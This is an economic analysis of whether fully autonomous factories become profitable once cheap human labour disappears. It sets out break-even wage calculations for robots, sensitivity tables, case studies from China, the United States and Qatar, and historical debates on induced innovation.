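# Whether autonomous factories become viable when cheap human labour is no longer available

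## What the claim says and what it assumes

Factories that run almost without people have existed in a few industries for decades but remain rare. Singh (2026), in *Where are We in Lights-Out Manufacturing in 2026?*, dates the ambition to the 1980s, when numerical control, which uses programs to steer machine tools, raised hopes of machines that never had to stop. One explanation is that human workers were cheap enough to make full automation a poor investment. If that is right, autonomous factories should become worth building once cheap workers are gone and AI-controlled robots are cheap and capable. Researchers who forecast explosive economic growth rely on this claim, as do governments with ageing workforces and manufacturers bringing production home from low-wage countries.

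Shenyang Machine Tool, a manufacturer in north-eastern China, has a machining hall that looks like the factory in the claim. *探访“黑灯工厂”* (Wu and Hong, 2026) describes the hall at ten at night, with almost nobody on the floor and more than ten gantry machining centres, which are very large machine tools, cutting parts by themselves. A second report for the state news agency Xinhua, *市场最前沿·工厂探“新”丨老牌机床制造企业的“黑灯”实践* (Zou, 2026), describes how carts on rails deliver parts to the machines and the finished pieces go on to cleaning, a buffer store and inspection. Before the conversion, each worker minded at most two machines and loaded them by hand.

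People still work in the building. A night-shift inspector sits in a monitoring room beside the hall and watches machine temperatures, spindle condition, workpiece positions and energy use. Zou also quotes a workshop technician and the head of the production line. Wu and Hong mention software that raises an alarm when it detects an open flame or somebody smoking, presumably because people still walk through the hall. Neither article mentions who repairs a stalled cart or prepares the line for a new part. Whether the hall counts as an autonomous factory depends on whether the definition allows for these people.

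### Autonomous, near-autonomous and lights-out

An autonomous factory makes, moves, inspects and packs its product, and handles faults and maintenance, without people on site. A near-autonomous factory has no routine production workers, but a few people still maintain, repair, supervise or reconfigure it. Going by the two Xinhua descriptions, the Shenyang hall is near-autonomous, because the company still employs an inspector, even though the inspector loads no parts. *Automation And Robotics Will Not Solve Your Workforce Problem* (Zitz, 2026) argues that automation shifts a manufacturer's demand from operators to skilled technicians and trainers. Such technicians are typically the people who remain in a near-autonomous factory.

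Lights-out production is a looser term for running a line or a shift with nobody on the floor, whether or not people prepare and repair it at other times. Machine Design's *Barely There* (2023) describes this practice at Fabco-Air, a Florida maker of pneumatic actuators and valves. The day shift sets up the turning machines and tests each job. The machines then run all night and all weekend, while feeders supply the metal bars, robots collect the finished parts, and cameras check their dimensions. If something goes wrong, an operator at home checks a phone app and decides whether to drive in, which may not be worthwhile if the machine has only two hours of work left. The floor is unstaffed for most of the week, but the firm still employs people to set up the machines and deal with faults.

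The trade press often conflates these things. Singh defines lights-out manufacturing as a plant that keeps producing with no one on the floor, but acknowledges that the term covers a wide range of practices. *Lights-Out Manufacturing* (2021), from AMT, an American manufacturing technology association, advises most manufacturers to think of lights-out processes rather than a fully lights-out plant. Company statements also need careful reading. The founder of Xiaomi has said of its phone factory that "100% of the key processes are automated", but New Atlas noticed a few gowned people at work in its "war room".

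It is more useful to call a factory autonomous only if the plant itself handles its faults. People who handle them remotely are still its workers, and their wages belong in the cost of running the machines. Otherwise, an owner could make any factory autonomous by moving its control room off site. At an ore-processing plant owned by the steelmaker Ansteel, which Wu and Hong also describe, robots inspect and sweep while staff control the whole process from a centre two kilometres away. Singh makes a related point about digital twins, which are computer models of equipment that are updated with live data. A twin that only monitors equipment still needs someone on duty in the building to read its reports.

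Engineers also use "autonomous" to describe how a factory's software makes decisions, regardless of how many people work there. The *2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing* (2026) contrasts automated manufacturing, in which machines carry out predefined tasks by fixed rules or expert knowledge, with autonomous manufacturing, in which the system adapts to changing conditions. A plant that is autonomous in this sense can still have a full staff, and fixed rules can be enough to run a plant for a long time with nobody there if its product never varies.

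The claim is about strictly autonomous factories, with no people on site. This makes it harder to establish, because most of the plants that people cite in its favour are near-autonomous or run without people for only part of the day. A firm that has cut its production staff from two hundred to five has already saved nearly all the wages it could. Removing the last five would have its own costs, and whether it would pay is a separate question.

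### Dearer workers and cheaper machines

Either of two independent changes could lead a firm to replace workers with machines. Human labour can become more expensive, or impossible to hire at the usual wage, because of changes in births, migration, schooling or what other employers pay. Machine labour can become cheaper as engineering improves and manufacturers build robots on a larger scale. The cost of machine labour here is the full cost of an hour of machine work, including purchase, energy, repair and supervision, adjusted for speed and stoppages.

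The phrase "declining labour costs", which often appears in forecasts of autonomous factories, refers to the second change, a fall in the cost of machine labour. It sounds as if human wages are falling, which would make a robot a worse buy. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives an example in which a robot costs $30,000 and a worker costs $30 an hour. The robot's low price is enough to make it the better buy, without any rise in wages.

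For the choice between worker and machine, only the ratio of the two prices matters. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), a paper in economics, has a compact way to write this down. A unit of some task costs W when a worker does it. When a machine does it, the cost is R/A, where R is the price of capital and A is the amount of the task that a unit of capital gets done. The share of cost that a firm saves by switching to the machine is then

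saving = 1 − R/(A × W)

Suppose a task costs $10 with a worker and $12 with a machine, so the firm keeps the worker. If the worker's cost doubles to $20, the machine becomes 40% cheaper than the worker. It also becomes 40% cheaper if the worker's cost stays at $10 and the machine's cost halves to $6.

The two cases differ for the firm's customers, however. In the first, the task used to cost $10 and now costs $12, so the firm is worse off even after automating, and a competitor in a country where workers still cost $10 can undersell it. In the second, the task costs $6, so the firm can undersell the competitor. The ratio determines whether workers or robots do the task, but the level of cost has a lot to do with whether the firm keeps making the product there at all. Losing its cheap workers may make a factory a good candidate for both automation and closure.

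Cheap labour here means workers whose full cost per unit of output is below that of a machine able to do the same task. On this definition, cheap labour can disappear without any worker leaving or getting a raise, because the machine's cost can fall below theirs. The claim is then nearly a tautology, because "viable" and "no cheap labour" both mean roughly that machines cost less than workers. To have content, the claim must be that labour scarcity would make a real difference to which factories firms build. Scarcity means a fall in the number of workers available at a given wage, which shows up as higher wages, unfilled jobs or both.

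### What counts as viable

"Viable" can mean that an autonomous factory is technically possible, profitable for one firm, or normal across an industry. Unless otherwise noted, this report uses the second meaning. An autonomous factory is viable if a particular company, given its product, wages and cost of borrowing, makes more profit with it than with the best alternative.

What is possible and what is profitable can come far apart. In 2012 Philips was making electric shavers in two ways at once, as Markoff (2012), in *Skilled Work, Without the Worker*, reported. Hundreds of workers assembled them by hand at a factory on the Chinese coast, and 128 robot arms did the same work at a sister factory in the Dutch countryside. Philips plainly knew how to build the robotic line, and it could have put one in China. If the difference in wages was the reason it did not, then the robotic line was possible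 in both countries and profitable in only one. (The Dutch line had people to supervise it, so it was not an autonomous factory either.)

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed a standard economic model in which the two limits appear separately, and *There is power in general equilibrium* (2023) restates it. The model orders all the tasks of production from most to least suited to machines. Workers cost less than machines beyond one point in this order, and no machine can do the task with existing technology beyond another. Firms automate up to whichever point comes first.

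A rise in wages moves the cost limit to the right and leaves the technical limit where it was. If the cost limit came first, firms will automate more tasks. If the technical limit came first, they were already using every machine worth having, and dearer labour only makes them poorer. The claim therefore rests on a diagnosis of why factories still have people in them, namely that workers have been cheap and not that machines have been incapable. (Dear labour might in time also direct inventors towards saving it, an idea that economists call induced innovation, and in that case the technical limit moves too, but later.)

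Automating a factory can require both expensive labour and capable robots, so better robots alone may not change it. Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) models economic growth as automation advances. In the model, making more tasks automatable raises output only up to a threshold, which depends on how abundant capital is relative to labour. Beyond that threshold, further advances have no effect on output because people can still do the newly automatable tasks more cheaply.

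It is harder for autonomous factories to become normal across an industry than to be profitable for one firm. A single firm can order robots without affecting their price and hire the few engineers who know how to install them. If a whole industry tries to do this in the same five years, both robots and engineers will be in short supply.

### The six premises

Written out in full, the claim needs six things to be true.

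1. Machines can undercut workers at some wage. There has to be a break-even wage, the hourly cost of a worker at which a firm is indifferent between the worker and the machine, and it has to lie within the range that factory wages might reach. A break-even wage of $500 an hour would be no help.
2. Scarcity leads firms to machines and not to other responses. A company short of workers can also move abroad, bring in migrants, raise its prices, simplify the product, make less of it or shut.
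3. Cheap human labour will in fact be unavailable. It is not enough for it to become scarce in one country if production can go to another.
4. Machines can do the remaining tasks, the ones that people still do in today's most automated plants.
5. Removing the last workers pays. The few who remain may do rare and varied jobs, so that a machine to replace them costs a great deal and stands idle most of the time.
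6. Machines stay affordable when everyone wants them.

If the first four premises hold, a firm would need only a handful of technicians to run a factory. The fifth is needed to eliminate those jobs too. Evidence that robots are cheaper than assembly workers does not show that they could also replace the electrician. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Forethought's research note on how fast robots could build more robots, allows for a long middle period in which people keep the tasks where they have a strong comparative advantage, but predicts that robots will eventually do better at all of them.

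The sixth premise concerns the price of machines when many investors rush to buy them. Binder is among the most confident that automated industry will grow quickly, but still expects investors to outbid other buyers for machinery at first, raising the prices of physical goods before they fall. A break-even wage calculated from today's robot prices would then be wrong.

Multiplying the probabilities of the six premises would be a mistake, partly because autonomous factories could arrive even if the third premise failed. Machines could become cheap enough to beat even plentiful workers, in which case the prediction would come true, but not because cheap labour had ended. Binder makes a similar argument that does not require the workforce to shrink. In it, the inability to manufacture new workers permanently limits production, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do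 people's cognitive work at a competitive cost, would remove that limit.

The premises can also conflict. AI will probably be able to do a lot of office work before it can run a robot in a factory, and the people who did that work will look for other jobs. Forethought expects a stage before autonomous factories in which AI systems direct human manual workers, and suggests that the movement of office workers into manual jobs could by itself double physical output. Binder also thinks it plausible that more people would crowd into factories while the investment boom lasted. On either account, the supply of factory labour might peak just as machines become able to replace it. That labour need not be cheap, because in Binder's boom higher prices make it worth restarting idle factories and making fuller use of underused ones, which raises demand for workers.

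## What an hour of machine work costs beside an hour of human work

A firm pays a worker by the hour, but it pays most of a robot's cost before the robot does any work. It then has to earn that money back over several years. To compare the two, the firm needs to convert the robot's cost into an hourly figure, called the break-even wage.

### The break-even wage, step by step

The firm first pays the purchase price, P, and the integration cost, G, which is the cost of fitting the robot into a production line, including tooling, programming, safety equipment and testing. It either borrows this money or gives up what the money could have earned elsewhere. Spread over a working life of n years at a yearly interest rate r, the outlay costs k × (P + G) a year, where

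k = r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Banks use the same formula to work out the fixed payment on a mortgage. At 10% interest over five years, k is 0.264, so every $1,000 of outlay costs $264 a year, compared with $200 without interest.

The firm then adds its yearly bills for electricity (E), computing (C), repair (M) and supervision (S), and divides the total by the amount of work it gets. A robot on duty for H hours a year, working for a share u of them at v times a person's speed, does H × u × v hours of human work. So

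break-even wage = [k × (P + G) + E + C + M + S] / (H × u × v)

The values below describe an invented but plausible general-purpose robot working two shifts.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | purchase price | $30,000 |
| G | integration cost | $30,000 |
| n | working life | 5 years |
| r | yearly interest rate | 10% |
| E | electricity per year | $120 |
| C | computing per year | $4,000 |
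| M | repair per year | $4,500 |
| S | supervision per year | $5,000 |
| H | hours on duty per year | 4,000 |
| u | uptime relative to a person | 0.9 |
| v | speed relative to a person | 0.5 |

The purchase price comes from Binder's example. The electricity figure comes from *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025) by the writer Benjamin Todd, which assumes that a humanoid draws 0.3 kilowatts at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. Todd thought the AI might cost as much as $10 an hour to run at first and that this would fall about threefold each year, so $1 an hour is a fair guess for late 2026. Repair is 15% of the purchase price, the middle of the 10–20% range for service robots in *CostNav* (2025), a benchmark that puts a money value on robot performance. Supervision assumes one person at $25 an hour for every 20 robots. The integration cost is a guess, and assumes that fitting the robot in costs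 as much as buying it. Half of human speed is generous compared with one recent measurement. In *Models Matter* (2026), Voigt and Haddadin timed a single robot arm at 25–33% of human speed on four industrial assembly jobs.

With these values, the yearly charge on the outlay is about $15,800 and the four bills come to about $13,600, for a total of $29,400. This spending replaces 1,800 hours of human work, a little less than one full-time job, so the break-even wage is about $16.40 an hour.

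Suppose workers at three factories cost $30, $8 and $3 an hour, including taxes and benefits. At $30, the robot does work worth $54,000 a year, and the firm gains about $24,600 by using it. At $8, the work is worth $14,400 and the firm loses about $15,000. At $3, the firm loses about $24,000.

The robot's yearly bills alone come to about $7.60 per hour of human work, so the factory paying $3 an hour would lose money even if the robot and its installation were free. Supervisors there would presumably cost less too, but cutting their pay by 90% would only bring the yearly bills down to about $5 an hour.

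### Which inputs matter most

The next table shows the effect of halving and doubling the inputs one at a time. Electricity, computing and supervision costs rise and fall with hours on duty, as repair costs do with the purchase price.

| Input | Break-even wage if halved | Break-even wage if doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | $32.70 | $8.20 |
| Uptime | $32.70 | $14.70 (at the maximum of 100%) |
| Hours on duty | $27.70 | $10.70 |
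| Purchase price | $12.90 | $23.30 |
| Working life | $23.30 | $13.00 |
| Integration cost | $14.20 | $20.80 |
| Interest rate | $15.30 | $18.70 |

Speed and uptime matter most because the whole cost is divided by them, while the robot's price affects only part of it. Halving either one is the only change in the table that makes the robot a bad buy at $30. The interest rate matters much less for a machine that wears out in five years.

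None of these changes on its own makes the robot worth buying where workers cost $8 or $3 an hour, although doubling its speed comes close at $8. If the robot reaches full human speed and its price and integration cost both halve, the break-even wage falls to $5.40. If one supervisor can also look after 100 robots and computing costs 25 cents an hour, it falls to $3.40. It drops below $3, to about $2.60, only if the robot also lasts ten years.

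Running the robot day and night doubles its daily hours for the same outlay, but probably wears it out sooner. If doubling its hours halves its life and doubles its repair bill, the break-even wage is $15.40, hardly better than before.

Some of the machine's cost is wages. If labour becomes scarce, the people who supervise, repair and install robots become more expensive too. If all wages double, and assuming wages make up half of the repair and integration costs, the break-even wage rises from $16.40 to about $22.60. A firm that was right to keep its workers at $15 an hour would still switch to robots at $30. Scarcity therefore favours the machine, but by less than it would if machine costs stayed fixed. Technicians' wages could rise more than other workers'. Davies (2026), in *الروبوتات تسد نقص العمالة في الشركات الأمريكية*, a Financial Times article that Al Bayan ran in Arabic, cites an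 American index on which the technicians who install and maintain automated systems are scarcer than almost any other group of skilled workers.

Integration also has a cost that depends little on the number of robots. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) adds the up-front engineering cost of an AI system to the discounted cost of maintaining it, using figures from an IBM project. In 2024 dollars, the project cost about $2.14 million to build and $295,000 a year to maintain. It was a forecasting system, not a robot, so its costs are only a rough guide to those of custom engineering. At a 10% discount rate over five years, building and maintaining such a system costs about $860,000 a year. That adds 50 cents to the break-even wage if spread over 1,000 robots like the one above, almost $5 over 100, and $48 over ten.

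Small firms therefore find automation hard to justify even when robots are cheap. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026), a survey of AI models that control robots, lists high system cost as a barrier to adoption and reports that engineers lack common standards for integrating new research into industrial systems. Such firms would save more with a robot that could learn a new job without custom engineering than with a cheaper robot arm.

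### Robot prices in late 2026

Robots are much cheaper than they were two years ago. In the 2024 General Robots newsletter *Humanoid Robots: Dollars and GPTs*, a roboticist who had worked at Google X asked a mechanical engineer what a humanoid would cost in quantities of 10,000. The engineer guessed $150,000, or perhaps $120,000 with a lot of effort. By August 2026, the Shenzhen manufacturer EngineAI said a humanoid able to do practical tasks cost less than 100,000 yuan, or about $14,500, according to TechNode's *ENGINEAI says general-purpose humanoid robot costs have fallen below RMB100,000* (2026). That figure is the manufacturer's own claim about its product, and "practical tasks" may not include factory work.

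Smaller machines cost even less. In June, the Chinese company Unitree cut the starting price of its R1 humanoid from 39,900 yuan ($5,800) to 29,900 yuan (about $4,300), according to Xinhua's *Unitree makes humanoid robots more affordable* (2026). Two months later it launched a seven-jointed arm starting at 9,900 yuan (about $1,400), according to TechNode's *Unitree launches a seven-axis dexterous arm starting at RMB9,900* (2026). Binder puts the price of Unitree's child-sized G1 at about $13,500 and says Tesla is aiming for $20,000 for its full-sized Optimus.

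These prices have a limited effect on the break-even wage. If the robot in the example cost $5,000 and did the same work, the break-even wage would fall from $16.40 to $10.60. If the robot were free and never broke down, the wage would still be $9.50, because integration, computing and supervision would then make up nearly all of the cost. Lower robot prices alone would therefore not make automation worthwhile for a factory that pays workers $8 an hour, and a faster robot would help it much more.

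Falling prices also give buyers a reason to wait. National Business Daily's *人形机器人价格大降价* (2026) reported in June that humanoids were being sold in bulk clearance sales, a year after buyers had queued to pay nearly a million yuan each for them. Early buyers own machines with little resale value, and their competitors can equip themselves for a fraction of the price. A factory paying $30 an hour for labour should still gain from buying at once, because a year's delay costs it about $24,600 in lost savings. A factory paying $18 an hour would gain only about $3,000 a year by buying now. If it expects the price to halve within a year, it would do better to wait, because the lower price would add about $6,200 to its savings in every later year.

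Government policy could instead raise prices, at least in the United States. On 28 October 2026 President Trump signed a proclamation finding that imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security. Stan (2026) explains in *Robot imports ‘threaten to impair the national security’, Trump says* that it sets no tariffs for now. Officials must first negotiate with trading partners and update the president within 180 days, after which tariffs, quotas or fees remain possible. That period ends on 26 April 2027, according to Sun (2026) in *Who Builds the Machines That Build the Machines?* Davies says the White House held back because American manufacturers cannot yet meet the country's demand for robots. Machine tools are in a similar position. Sun calculates that the United States imported $5.8 billion of the $11.4 billion worth it used in 2025.

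The proclamation specifies no tariff rate. By the formula, a 25% tariff on the $30,000 robot would raise the break-even wage by about $1.70 an hour if passed on in full, and by more if it also applied to the equipment around the robot. ifeng's *特朗普认定进口威胁国家安全，却暂缓加税，为制造业成本留出缓冲* (2026) reports that the investigation covered clamping fixtures, tool changers and presses as well as robots. It also reports critics' warnings that tariffs would make equipment more expensive and so hinder the revival of American manufacturing. In most American factories, a tariff of this size would delay some purchases but would not determine whether robots are cheaper than human labour.

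### Testing the published estimates

Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a $30-an-hour worker could pay for itself in six weeks. This is correct if the robot runs nonstop, because it must work 1,000 hours to earn back its price and a week has 168 hours. In a factory with one 40-hour job to fill, payback would take 25 weeks, or about a year if integration cost another $30,000. Adding the repair, computing and supervision costs from the example, scaled to a single shift, extends this to 14 months. If the robot also worked at half of human speed, payback would take nearly three years.

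Even a three-year payback may be a good investment if the robot lasts for five years. But the six-week figure is a problem because a rush to buy robots depends on the payback time. If a firm can double its money every few weeks, it will borrow as much as it can to buy more robots. A robot with a three-year payback is an ordinary industrial investment that has to compete with other uses of the firm's money.

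*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar estimate for a more expensive machine. It assumes a $100,000 humanoid that works about five times the hours of a 40-hour employee, and concludes that the robot would return 200% a year and pay for itself in under six months. To return $200,000 a year, the robot must earn about $23 for every hour of the year after running costs. That is plausible in a rich country if the robot works as fast as a person. At half that speed, work that takes a person an hour would have to be worth more than $46.

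General Robots estimates that a robot costs $26,000 a year. The hardware costs $60,000 and lasts three years, which comes to $20,000 a year. Two repairs a year, with shipping and lost work, add $4,000. Supervision adds $2,000, because one remote operator looks after 50 robots and somebody on site spends a little time on them. The robot replaces a worker at $30 an hour for six eight-hour shifts a week, or about $75,000 of labour a year, so it seems to return 188% on its annual cost.

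The newsletter then drops the assumption that an hour of robot work is worth an hour of human work. Robots in demonstrations at the time took two to ten times as long as people, and they stood idle when their one task ran out. If a robot takes three times as long as a person and is idle 15% of the time, its work is worth $21,000 a year, $5,000 less than it costs. The formula's break-even wage rises from $10.40 to about $36.80. To break even at a wage of $30, the robot would have to work at 41% of human speed. The hardware price now looks high, but the conclusion about speed does not depend on it.

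Voigt and Haddadin base their estimate on a robot they had tested. They spread $60,000 over 20,000 working hours, which gives $3 an hour. The robot works at 25% of human speed, so the equivalent of an hour of human work costs $12. This is 20–39% of an assembly worker's wage in the high-wage countries they examined, which implies wages of roughly $31 to $60 an hour. They find the robot close to break-even in China and Mexico.

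Their calculation leaves out interest, repair and supervision. For a robot that works at a quarter of human speed, every dollar added to its hourly cost raises the break-even wage by four dollars. Adding interest at 10%, annual repairs at 15% of the robot's price and one supervisor for every 20 robots raises the break-even wage to about $23 an hour. The robot would remain a good buy in rich countries, where wages are well above this, but it would no longer be close to competitive in China or Mexico.

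Todd looks further ahead, to robots that cost less than $1 an hour to run. Todd starts with humanoids at about $100,000 each, with perhaps 10,000 made a year, and assumes that the cost falls by 20% each time production doubles, a middling rate compared with other industries. Ten doublings would multiply production by about a thousand and bring the price down to about $10,000. A humanoid contains about a tenth as much material as a car, so Todd thinks the price might eventually fall by another factor of ten, to $1,000, but doubles this estimate to $2,000 in case fine motor control remains hard to manufacture.

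A $10,000 robot that works day and night for three years costs about 40 cents an hour in hardware. Repairs roughly double that, and electricity adds 3 cents. Computing starts at $10 an hour but becomes negligible after six years of threefold annual improvement. The total is then a little over 80 cents an hour. The same calculation gives about 20 cents for a $2,000 robot, and about $18 with the inputs for early 2025, more than half of it for computing.

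Adding interest barely changes these results. The important omission is supervision. One supervisor at $25 an hour for every 20 robots costs $1.25 per robot-hour, which is more than everything else put together. If the $10,000 robot also worked at half speed with 90% uptime, the break-even wage would be about $4.70. Todd does say that the scenario is one in which robots can truly substitute for people, and that clumsier robots would sell less. The sub-$1 figure is therefore best read as the cost of a machine that needs almost no human attention, which is a statement about its abilities as much as its price. (A further fall in price could come from robots building robots, but that requires much of the automation whose cost is in question.)

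### From one worker to the whole plant

Labour's share of a product's cost limits how much a factory can save by replacing workers with robots. If direct labour, meaning the pay of the people who make the product, is 10% of unit cost, replacing all of them with robots that cost half as much lowers unit cost by 5%. The saving would reach 10% only if the robots cost nothing. Doubling wages would raise unit cost by 10%.

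If workers cost $30 an hour and robots do the same work for $16.40, replacing all the workers cuts the unit cost by 4.5%. If wages double and the robots' cost stays the same, the saving rises to 13%, about triple, even though labour is a small part of the cost. This supports the claim that scarce labour makes autonomous factories worth building, but the savings are modest. A firm could lose a 4.5% saving through a few weeks of stoppages while it gets the new line working.

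Labour's share of costs varies a lot between industries. Fang, Tao and Li (2026), in *Capability Thresholds and Manufacturing Topology*, count 70–80 steps in assembling a smartphone, of which people do about 50–55. If each manual step takes half a minute and a worker costs $8 an hour, labour costs about $3.50 a phone. For a phone with $350 of components, that is 1% of the component cost.

Cars are similar. Fang and colleagues note that a modern car plant with 1,000 robots still employs 3,000–5,000 people. Suppose it employs 4,000, each working 1,800 hours a year at $50 an hour, and makes 250,000 cars a year that cost $30,000 each to produce. Labour then costs $1,440 a car, just under 5% of the production cost.

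Labour makes up a larger share of the cost of clothing. If a shirt needs half an hour of work and $4 of cloth and other inputs, labour is 27% of its cost at $3 an hour and 79% at $30. The times and prices are assumptions, but reasonable changes to them would not alter the ranking of products by labour share. Losing cheap workers would more than triple the cost of the shirt and add about 3% to the cost of the phone. The clothing industry therefore has the most to gain from automation, but limp fabric is still difficult for robots to handle.

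Even a small labour share can matter to the company that does the assembly. A contract manufacturer with a 3% margin would increase its profit by a third if it saved 1% of the cost of a phone. The shares also leave out the labour in bought-in parts. If wages rise across a whole country, suppliers raise their prices too, so the cost of the final product rises by more than the increase in the factory's own payroll. Automating the whole supply chain could therefore save a lot, even though automating one assembly plant saves little.

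Running expensive equipment at night can be worth more to a firm than saving the operator's pay. A $500,000 machine tool with a ten-year life costs about $81,000 a year at 10% interest. That is $41 an hour if the machine runs for 2,000 hours a year, but less than $14 if it runs for 6,000. The longer schedule therefore saves $27 for every hour of cutting, provided the shop has enough orders. Fabco-Air's unattended nights make sense on these grounds even though the firm keeps its day shift. The Texas aerospace supplier M3, which Davies describes, hopes to go from one operator per machine to one for every five. If an operator costs $30 an hour, this would save $24 per machine-hour, slightly less than the gain from running at night.

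Steadier quality can also save money. In a plant where materials make up 80% of the cost, cutting waste from 3% to 1% saves about 1.6% of unit cost, more than a third of the 4.5% saved by replacing every worker. If robots damaged more parts than workers do, the extra waste would raise costs at the same rate.

A factory that replaces most of its workers gets most of the possible savings on wages but few of those on heating, lighting and floor space. Fang and colleagues point out that a factory which has automated 70% of its tasks still needs break rooms, parking, comfortable temperatures and safety procedures for the people who do the rest. They estimate that a firm can drop these only when robots can do 90–98% of the tasks, weighted by value, depending on the industry. Removing the last workers therefore brings an extra saving that a comparison between one robot and one worker leaves out,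 though in a plant with five technicians left it may be little more than the cost of a small heated room and a few parking spaces.

### Qatar, where labour is still cheap

Qatar is a useful test because its employers can hire foreign workers at very low wages. *Evaluating the Economic Feasibility of Labor Replacement Through Robotics and Automation* (Eldakruri and Senyurek, 2025) reports a minimum wage of 1,000 riyals a month, about $275, covering around 280,000 low-wage workers. For a 48-hour week, that wage is about $1.30 an hour, before the costs of housing, food and recruitment.

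The study concludes that adopting robots is economically viable. In its simulation, a 5% increase in the stock of robots raises output by about 1.5% and displaces 3.2% of the workforce. But the study doesn't give the price of a robot or estimate how long one would take to pay for itself. Its model assumes that more robots produce more output, which can be true even when the robots cost more than the output is worth. The labour demand equation, as printed, also has the wrong sign, so employers hire more workers when wages rise and fewer when robots become more expensive.

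The break-even formula gives a much less favourable answer. With supervisors at a tenth of American pay, the example robot would cost about $13.90 per hour of human work, more than ten times the minimum wage. The improved version, at $2.60, would still cost twice as much as the worker, or about the same if housing and the other costs doubled the employer's bill. Outdoor work would cost more, since Eldakruri and Senyurek put maintenance 40% higher in the desert because of dust and heat. A Qatari factory might still buy machines for precision, or for jobs too dangerous for people, but not to save on labour at these wages.

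## Why scarce labour sometimes leads to machines and sometimes does not

Cheap labour gives Qatari employers a good reason not to buy robots. Without it, they might buy robots, but they might also build less or find workers elsewhere. Economists have disagreed since the 1930s about how often scarce labour leads to machines, and much of the disagreement is about what else changes when wages rise.

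### Dear labour as a spur to invention

The English economist John Hicks, in *Distribution and Economic Progress* (1932), asked why most inventions seemed to save labour and few saved capital. Hicks thought this might be an illusion, because people notice an invention more when it puts someone out of work, but preferred another explanation, induced innovation. A change in the relative prices of labour and capital is "a spur to invention", and inventors try to save whichever has become more expensive. Capital in Europe had grown faster than the workforce for centuries, so inventors there had mostly tried to save labour.

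Hicks thought invention was only one possible response to more expensive labour. A country can also make fewer of the goods that need a lot of labour, for example by giving up clothing and making chemicals instead, and firms can adopt methods they already knew but that did not pay when wages were lower.

Hicks also noticed that a rise in wages can lead to an invention that would have been profitable even at the old wages, if anyone had thought of it. Suppose a shortage of welders leads a firm to develop a welding robot, and the robot turns out to be cheaper than welders ever were. Factories in low-wage countries would then buy it too. Hicks considered such inventions uncommon, but thought they were the only kind that could really threaten workers' incomes.

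In *American and British Technology in the Nineteenth Century* (1962), the economic historian H. J. Habakkuk argued that American manufacturers adopted machines faster than British ones because American workers were more expensive and slightly higher pay would not attract many more of them. *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (Acemoglu, 2010) quotes his remark that this "seems obvious", but it is less obvious given that American interest rates were also higher than British ones, which made machines expensive to own.

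The economic historian Robert Allen makes a similar argument about Britain's industrial revolution, but adds the price of energy. British wages were unusually high and British energy was unusually cheap, so machines were profitable to use there, and therefore to invent. The spinning jenny, the water frame and the carding machine all cut the labour needed to make cotton yarn. According to Acemoglu, they spread rapidly in Britain but much more slowly in France and India, where lower wages meant they would have saved less money.

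Humphries and Schneider dispute the evidence on wages. They found that hand spinners earned little even compared with other working women, and that neither their wages nor their piece rates changed in a way that could explain the invention and spread of the spinning jenny. Allen replied with new evidence and maintains that the hypothesis still holds. Humphries and Schneider then enlarged their dataset and got the same result.

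If they are right, the best-known example of induced innovation is a poor one. Either way, a country can have high average wages and still pay very little in the trade that machines take over. An inventor cares how much the workers a machine would replace cost per unit of output, so a high national wage would not be enough to explain the invention of a spinning machine.

### Machines are made by workers too

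The Australian economist W. E. G. Salter raised a more basic objection in *Productivity and Technical Change* (1960). Workers build machines, and other workers mine the ore and make the steel that go into them. If all wages rise in the same proportion, the price of machines may rise by as much. Machines are then no cheaper relative to labour than before, and firms have no new reason to replace workers.

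Salter also doubted that expensive labour would lead inventors to focus on saving labour. A firm wants to reduce its total cost, and a dollar saved on materials is worth as much to it as a dollar saved on wages. Higher wages make the firm keener on any invention that cuts costs.

A little algebra shows how strong the point about machine prices is. Suppose wages rise by a factor g, and a share s of the machine's cost consists of wages that rise with them. The cost of a worker relative to the machine then changes by a factor of

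g / (1 + s × (g − 1))

If wages double, workers become 100% more expensive relative to a machine whose cost includes no wages, and 33% more expensive relative to one whose cost is half wages. If the machine's cost is all wages, it doubles too, so the relative cost of workers does not change.

The robot in the earlier example had a break-even wage of $16.40 an hour, so a firm paying $15 kept its workers. If all wages double and the robot's cost doubles too, the firm pays $30 but the break-even wage rises to $32.80, so it still keeps them. The firm switches to the robot only if the wages that double account for less than about 83% of the robot's original cost. In the earlier calculation, which held the purchase price fixed, they accounted for only about 38%, so the firm switched.

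There are three main ways for the share to be low:

- The firm can import the machine from a country where wages have not risen. It still pays local wages for installation and repair, and a fall in its own currency could wipe out the advantage.
- The machine's makers, and their suppliers, can use little labour. (In the extreme case, machines make the machines.)
- The rise in wages can be confined to the firms that use the machine. If a country stops admitting farm or factory workers from abroad, their employers lose cheap labour, but the engineers who design robots cost about what they did before.

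Firms also have more reason to mechanise when machine prices lag behind wages. Eric Schiff (1961), in *Factor Substitution and the Composition of Input*, accepted that higher wages raise the price of machines but thought it too mechanical to assume that they always do so in proportion. In the United States, machinery prices had lagged well behind wages in the first decade after the Second World War. A firm that ordered machines during such a lag would have paid a price that reflected the old wages.

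Salter's objection is therefore strongest when every country runs short of workers at once and people still do most of the work of making robots. It is much weaker for a single country with an ageing workforce that buys robots from China.

### Adopting a machine and inventing one

A firm that adopts a machine only has to compare two costs. Joseph Zeira (2006), in *Machines as Engines of Growth*, turns this comparison into a threshold. Each task needs either some labour and a small amount of capital, such as tools, or a larger amount of capital in the form of a machine. The firm mechanises the task if

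extra capital needed / labour saved ≤ wage / cost of capital

Suppose a packer uses $10,000 of equipment, and a machine that does the same work costs $100,000. The extra capital is $90,000. At 10% interest over five years, it costs about $23,800 a year. For a packer who works 2,000 hours a year, the threshold is a wage of about $12 an hour. At $8 the firm keeps the packer, and at $15 it buys the machine. (The example ignores repairs and energy.)

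In Zeira's model, some tasks in an economy cost more to mechanise than others. Firms mechanise the cheapest first and move on to more expensive ones as wages rise relative to the cost of capital. Mechanised goods then become more plentiful, which raises wages in the remaining tasks and makes it worthwhile to mechanise more of them. If the economy is not productive enough to begin with, wages stay too low and the process stops or never starts.

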